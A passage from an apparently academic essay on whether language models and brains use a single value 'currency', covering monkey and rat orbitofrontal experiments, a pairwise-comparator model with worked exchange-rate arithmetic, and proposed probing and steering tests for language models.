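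This is good evidence that training can produce a currency when quantities vary, although the tasks encouraged one. Each good had a fixed worth that determined the reward, and the networks also had to predict it. Representing amounts would be less useful to a network trained on fixed pairs of options.

### What the experiments on brains can settle

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, who also worked on the stimulation experiments in monkeys, replies to Hayden and Niv in a BJKS Podcast interview, *89. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa*. He accepts that habits and many other behaviours need no valuation, but argues that some choices do. He also objects that Hayden and Niv don't explain how a "preference signal" would differ from a value signal.

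The main evidence for this reply comes from the stimulation experiments, in which the current shifted exchange rates towards the juice with the wider range of values, as predicted. A bias in a predicted direction is stronger evidence than a disruption of behaviour, because interference unrelated to valuation can also disrupt behaviour. Ballesta and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no causal evidence supported rival accounts, including those without an explicit comparison of values.

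Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, review experiments that complicate this. Well-trained rats made the same choices with the orbitofrontal cortex switched off, but they no longer adjusted normally after eating one of the foods beforehand. They also took longer to settle on a preference between two familiar foods never before offered together. The rats may have used stored preferences for practised pairs and worked out values only for new situations.

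Zhou and colleagues conclude that the area represents the structure of a task, which the brain can use to derive values when it needs them. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes the debate between this theory and the value theory as still open. The findings in rats are a reason to include new pairs of goods in tests on language models, because a model could also have memorised common comparisons.

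The dispute also depends on what counts as a currency. Spurrett's proximal currency only has to carry information about value that the selection process uses. Realists believe choosers have such a currency, and eliminativists deny it. Attributionists, including most economists, use a currency only to describe patterns in behaviour.

Spurrett also discusses an argument for a currency that doesn't depend on choices being orderly. Competing drives have to share one body, and this bottleneck makes it more likely that a unified measure of value decides between them. A language model has a similar bottleneck, since every choice passes through its output logits. But a model that follows a rule such as "food comes before schooling" also chooses through those logits. The model has to compare answers, which it can do without a common unit for goods.

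### Comparators that learn to agree

A system can make orderly tradeoffs without computing a value for any single offer. Suppose it has a separate comparator for each pair of goods. The comparator for goods i and j takes their quantities and computes

g_ij = a (ln q_i − ln q_j + c_ij)

where a sets the steepness and c_ij is a stored constant. The system tends to choose good i when g_ij is positive and good j when it is negative. The two goods balance when q_j/q_i = exp(c_ij), so exp(c_ij) is the exchange rate.

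Suppose the comparators learn separately and end up with inconsistent rates: 2 textbooks per hour of tutoring, 3 meals per textbook, but 4 meals per hour. With tutoring as good 1, textbooks as good 2 and meals as good 3, further training can make them agree by minimising

(c_12 + c_23 − c_13)²

The mismatch inside the brackets starts at ln 2 + ln 3 − ln 4, or about 0.405. Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers the first two constants by a third of this mismatch and raises the last by the same amount. The new rates are about 1.75 textbooks per hour, 2.62 meals per textbook and 4.58 meals per hour, which satisfy the multiplication rule.

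The system's choices now fit a single utility function, but no part of the system computes one. Both comparators that involve tutoring represent an hour of it as the quantity 1, and the exchange rates exist only in the constants for each pair. The table shows how this system would do on the tests for a currency.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definite indifference points | Pass | Each comparator balances at one ratio |
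| Multiplication rule | Pass | Training removed the mismatch |
| Fit a probe to meals, apply it to tutoring | Fail | The probe gives 1 hour the same reading as 1 meal |
| Fit a probe to all three goods | Pass | The probe learns a constant for each good |
| Push the quantity of tutoring up | Pass | Both of tutoring's rates rise by the same factor |
| Push one comparator | Fail | One rate changes and the others stay the same |
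| Give 1 hour the reading for 12 meals | Fail | The hour now counts as 12 hours, or about 55 meals |

The earlier table of pairwise rules had orderly tradeoffs without a currency, and it can also show an orderly shift, so the third premise is too strong. If a push makes the model treat 1 hour as 1.5 hours, tutoring's rates against textbooks and meals rise together, as they would if each hour were worth more. A researcher can check for this by asking the model how many hours are on offer. A push that changes only the worth of tutoring should leave the answer at 1.

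The stimulation experiments can't rule out such a comparator in monkeys. Suppose the cells encode quantities, the largest offers are Q_A and Q_B, and the current adds a share k of the range to each quantity. One unit of juice A then balances ρ′ units of juice B when

ρ (1 + k Q_A) = ρ′ + k Q_B

ρ′ − ρ = k (ρ Q_A − Q_B)

If ρ is the ratio of the juices' values, V_A/V_B, and the value ranges R_A and R_B are Q_A·V_A and Q_B·V_B, this equals k(R_A − R_B)/V_B. The value account predicts the same shift. Better evidence against comparators in monkeys comes from the neurons that responded equally to equally liked bundles of juice when the only alternative was an empty bundle, since a comparator for a pair of goods would have had nothing to compare.

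Comparators that have learned to agree are a borderline case under Spurrett's definition. Together they carry information about a consistent ranking, and the system uses that information to choose, but no state represents the worth of an hour of tutoring. They are not a value currency in the sense used here, because the equality condition requires a reading for each offer. Like the barter model, this design becomes implausible for hundreds of goods.

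### What a failed or partial test means

Suppose a researcher finds a direction that gives equal readings for equally valued amounts of meals and textbooks, but not for tutoring. The model may use comparators, or it may have several local currencies, such as one for goods that meet basic needs and another for goods that improve education. Spurrett doubts that one chooser could have several proximal currencies, because they would explain the same choice twice. Local currencies avoid this problem if each covers different choices.

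Alternatively, the model may have a single currency spread over many directions. Suppose an hour of tutoring is worth 6 meals, and ten directions each carry a tenth of the worth of every offer. A push that raises tutoring's reading along one direction by half adds only 5 percent to its total worth, so the exchange rate rises from 6 meals to 6.3. Deleting that direction removes a tenth of the worth of every offer, so exchange rates don't change. Nearly all of Gemma's choices stayed the same when Gilg and colleagues deleted the preference vector, and a currency like this would produce the same result.

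Brains may similarly represent value across several regions. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that researchers have found value signals in the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortex, part of the striatum and part of the thalamus. Interfering with these regions has often changed decisions, although the results for the orbitofrontal cortex conflict. A researcher who studied only one region could underestimate how far the whole system uses a common scale.

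A model that fails a test for a currency therefore doesn't necessarily have the context-bound motivations that shard theory describes. It could compare goods without a currency and still give the same exchange rates whether the conversation began with hunger or with school, as consistently as a model with a currency would. Evidence for separate drives has to come from differences between contexts, such as exchange rates that change when nothing relevant to the goods has changed.

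Success with one family of goods also does not prove that the model is a single optimizer. Spurrett explains that behavioural ecologists face a similar limit. They have had striking success in explaining how animals forage by assuming that animals maximise their net rate of energy intake. They have had much less success in explaining how animals divide their time between feeding, finding mates and avoiding predators, all of which a single measure of evolutionary fitness would have to cover.

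For a language model, the equivalent step is to test trades between families of goods. Suppose the model has consistent exchange rates among five charitable goods, and also among amounts of work on five kinds of task. If worth is proportional to quantity and one scale covers both families, a single exchange rate between a charitable good and a task should predict the other 24 rates between the families. If each family has its own currency, there is no reason to expect those predictions to hold.

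Some pairs of goods may have no exchange rate. Spurrett notes that some philosophers rank values *lexically*, so that any amount of one outweighs any amount of another. A model might refuse to falsify the charity's accounts for any number of meals, yet trade meals against tutoring on a consistent scale.
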